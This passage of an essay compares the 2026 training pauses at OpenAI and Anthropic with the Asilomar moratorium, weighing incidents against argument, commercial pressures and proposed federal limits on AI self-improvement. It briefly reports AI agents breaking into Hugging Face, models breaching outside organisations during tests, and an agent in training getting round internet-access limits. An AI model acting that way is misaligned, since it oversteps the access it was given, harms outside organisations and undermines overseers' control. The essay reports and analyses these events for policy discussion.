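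Both companies nevertheless paused some training later in the year. The details of the first three pauses below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) and a September report by the Press Trust of India. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Reinforcement learning is training in which the model gets rewards for doing tasks well.

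| Date in 2026 | Company | What it paused | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning aimed at products, for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | Some higher-risk reinforcement learning, for several weeks | It had disclosed in July that its models had breached outside organisations during tests |
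| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training had got round limits on internet access |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported the last of these on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is half its lead. According to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to work such as safety and security, and the company is moving more than a hundred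 others. But smaller experiments continue and will make up some of the lost time.

It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up. The company had raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November. Its share price rose 16 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement, but a broker recommended the shares that day and they joined a stock index, so investors may have had other reasons to buy. The Semafor editor Reed Albergotti argued that a slowdown would help AI companies financially, because each new model costs so much more than the last. If he is right, Anthropic may have benefited financially from some of this restraint.

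These pauses show that AI companies will sometimes stop work without a legal order. They are weaker evidence that companies will cooperate, because each company chose what to stop and when to resume. The 1974 moratorium, which lasted about seven months, covered scientists worldwide.

### Arguments and incidents

Three of the four pauses followed incidents. An earlier appeal based on argument alone failed. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The appeal drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), but no leading company announced such a pause. In 2026 OpenAI stopped some training within weeks of discovering what its own agents had done.

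The July letter owed something to both the attack on Hugging Face and earlier arguments about AI risk. Nolan reports that the attack had alarmed people throughout the industry, and the letter appeared soon afterwards, so the attack may explain why so many people were ready to sign. But the letter was mainly about AI designing its successors, which the attack did not involve. Earlier arguments explain that content. Anthropic had published research on the danger in June, and had already argued that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of AI development.

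Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that argument can be enough to prompt action. Amodei said the company had acted to hold itself to a higher standard, and that it had no credible concern that an incident had occurred. But he has an interest in presenting the decision as foresight, and nobody outside the company has confirmed his account. The delay also followed several months in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had repeatedly exceeded their limits. Those events could have persuaded Anthropic to raise its standard even if none of them directly caused the delay.

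The historical evidence is mixed. American physicists accepted secrecy in 1940, when German troops were overrunning France, but Berg's committee called for a moratorium when nobody had been hurt. The biologists gave up only a few types of experiment for a limited time, and people may be easier to persuade when the sacrifice is small. The four pauses of 2026 involve only two companies in the same few months, so they are far from four independent tests.

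If companies mostly respond to incidents, early work is still useful when it gives them something sensible to do afterwards, as research on chlorofluorocarbons did for governments once the ozone hole appeared. This depends on a warning incident that people can survive and that leaves enough time to act, which nobody can count on with AI.

### Where the comparison with Asilomar fails

AI researchers had already tried to draw on Asilomar's reputation. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference there and published 23 principles for making AI beneficial. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge reported that more than 1,500 people had signed them by the end of the month (CSER, 2017). The principles were voluntary and covered research, ethics and long-term issues. One was to plan for advanced AI with care and resources that matched its possible importance.

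The lawyer Hank Greely's post for Stanford Law School shows that others had used Asilomar in a similar way. In 2010 nearly 200 experts met there to discuss deliberately changing the climate. They recommended public involvement and open research but, as far as he could tell, did not call for a moratorium. The 2017 meeting on AI also didn't include a halt to research, which he thought was the defining feature of the original Asilomar meeting. The institute called for a halt six years later, after companies had built the systems in question.

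Blue and Hogan argue that the AI principles repeated Asilomar's faults and lost some of its strengths. The organisers again chose who took part, and critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender were absent. Some of the wording was too vague to guide anybody, such as the call for "constructive and healthy exchanges" between researchers and policy-makers. Blue and Hogan think the process diverted attention from existing harms, such as surveillance and discrimination, and helped companies control the debate about regulation.

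Their criticism of the guest list and the wording is persuasive. Their contrast between the familiar laboratory risks of 1975 and the speculative dangers of AI is less persuasive, because Grace found that the biologists were speculating too. They also accept that a pause would conflict with technology companies' desire for profit, which makes it harder to see the institute's 2023 letter as a service to the industry. Some of the behaviour that sounded speculative in 2017 has since happened, although an AI takeover has not.

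The two cases differ commercially. Biologists agreed on their rules before there was much of a biotechnology industry, and Berg later warned that once corporate scientists dominated a field, "it will simply be too late" for scientists to agree on rules with the public. Congress had not yet passed the kind of law Amodei wants when Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need and loses orders if they train fewer models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the case for a slowdown.

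Only a few American companies build the most advanced models, which ought to make agreement easier. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's study of self-governance, a concentrated market seemed to help DNA manufacturers agree on safety standards. But Amodei thinks Chinese models are usually no more than six to twelve months behind, so an American agreement that lasted longer than that could put a Chinese company ahead. The biologists also had foreign competitors and included them by inviting them to Asilomar.

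AI also has no dominant funder like NIH that could make safety rules a condition of its grants. AI companies get their money from customers and many investors. They may not be free to agree on a slowdown, because such an agreement could count as a cartel under competition law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal.

Amodei proposes a federal law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles, which include outside testing and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. In the version Amodei suggests, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different limit on the same day. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate at one level of capability before moving to the next.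 They did not explain what governments would do to a company that broke the rule, so their plan still lacks a means of enforcement like NIH's power over grants.

### Why AI has no result yet

Early action on AI does not yet count as a success or a failure, because the danger that worried MIRI has neither arrived nor gone away. Ord gives a one-in-ten chance that transformative AI is more than a century off, so its absence in 2050 would not prove him wrong. The attack on Hugging Face confirmed that AI agents can do serious things their developers did not intend, but not that AI will become able to take control from humanity.

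The AI case also involves many separate efforts. MIRI's mathematics, Ord's advice to recruit people, the 2017 principles and Anthropic's delay had different aims, and some may succeed while others achieve nothing. Early concern could also have increased the danger by drawing talented people into the field, much as Szilárd's fear of a German atomic bomb helped start American work on one.

The arrival of powerful AI, whether safe or disastrous, will not by itself show whether early work on its risks was worthwhile. If it arrives safely, the systems may have been easy to control, companies may have solved the problem because customers demanded it, or early researchers may have prevented a disaster. Even if a disaster happens, an effort that had cut its chance from 20 per cent to 10 would have been very valuable.

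Some smaller predictions will be easier to check. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January 2027. Outsiders should soon learn whether pretraining has resumed, but they will need evidence from inside the company to judge whether the delay made the next model safer.
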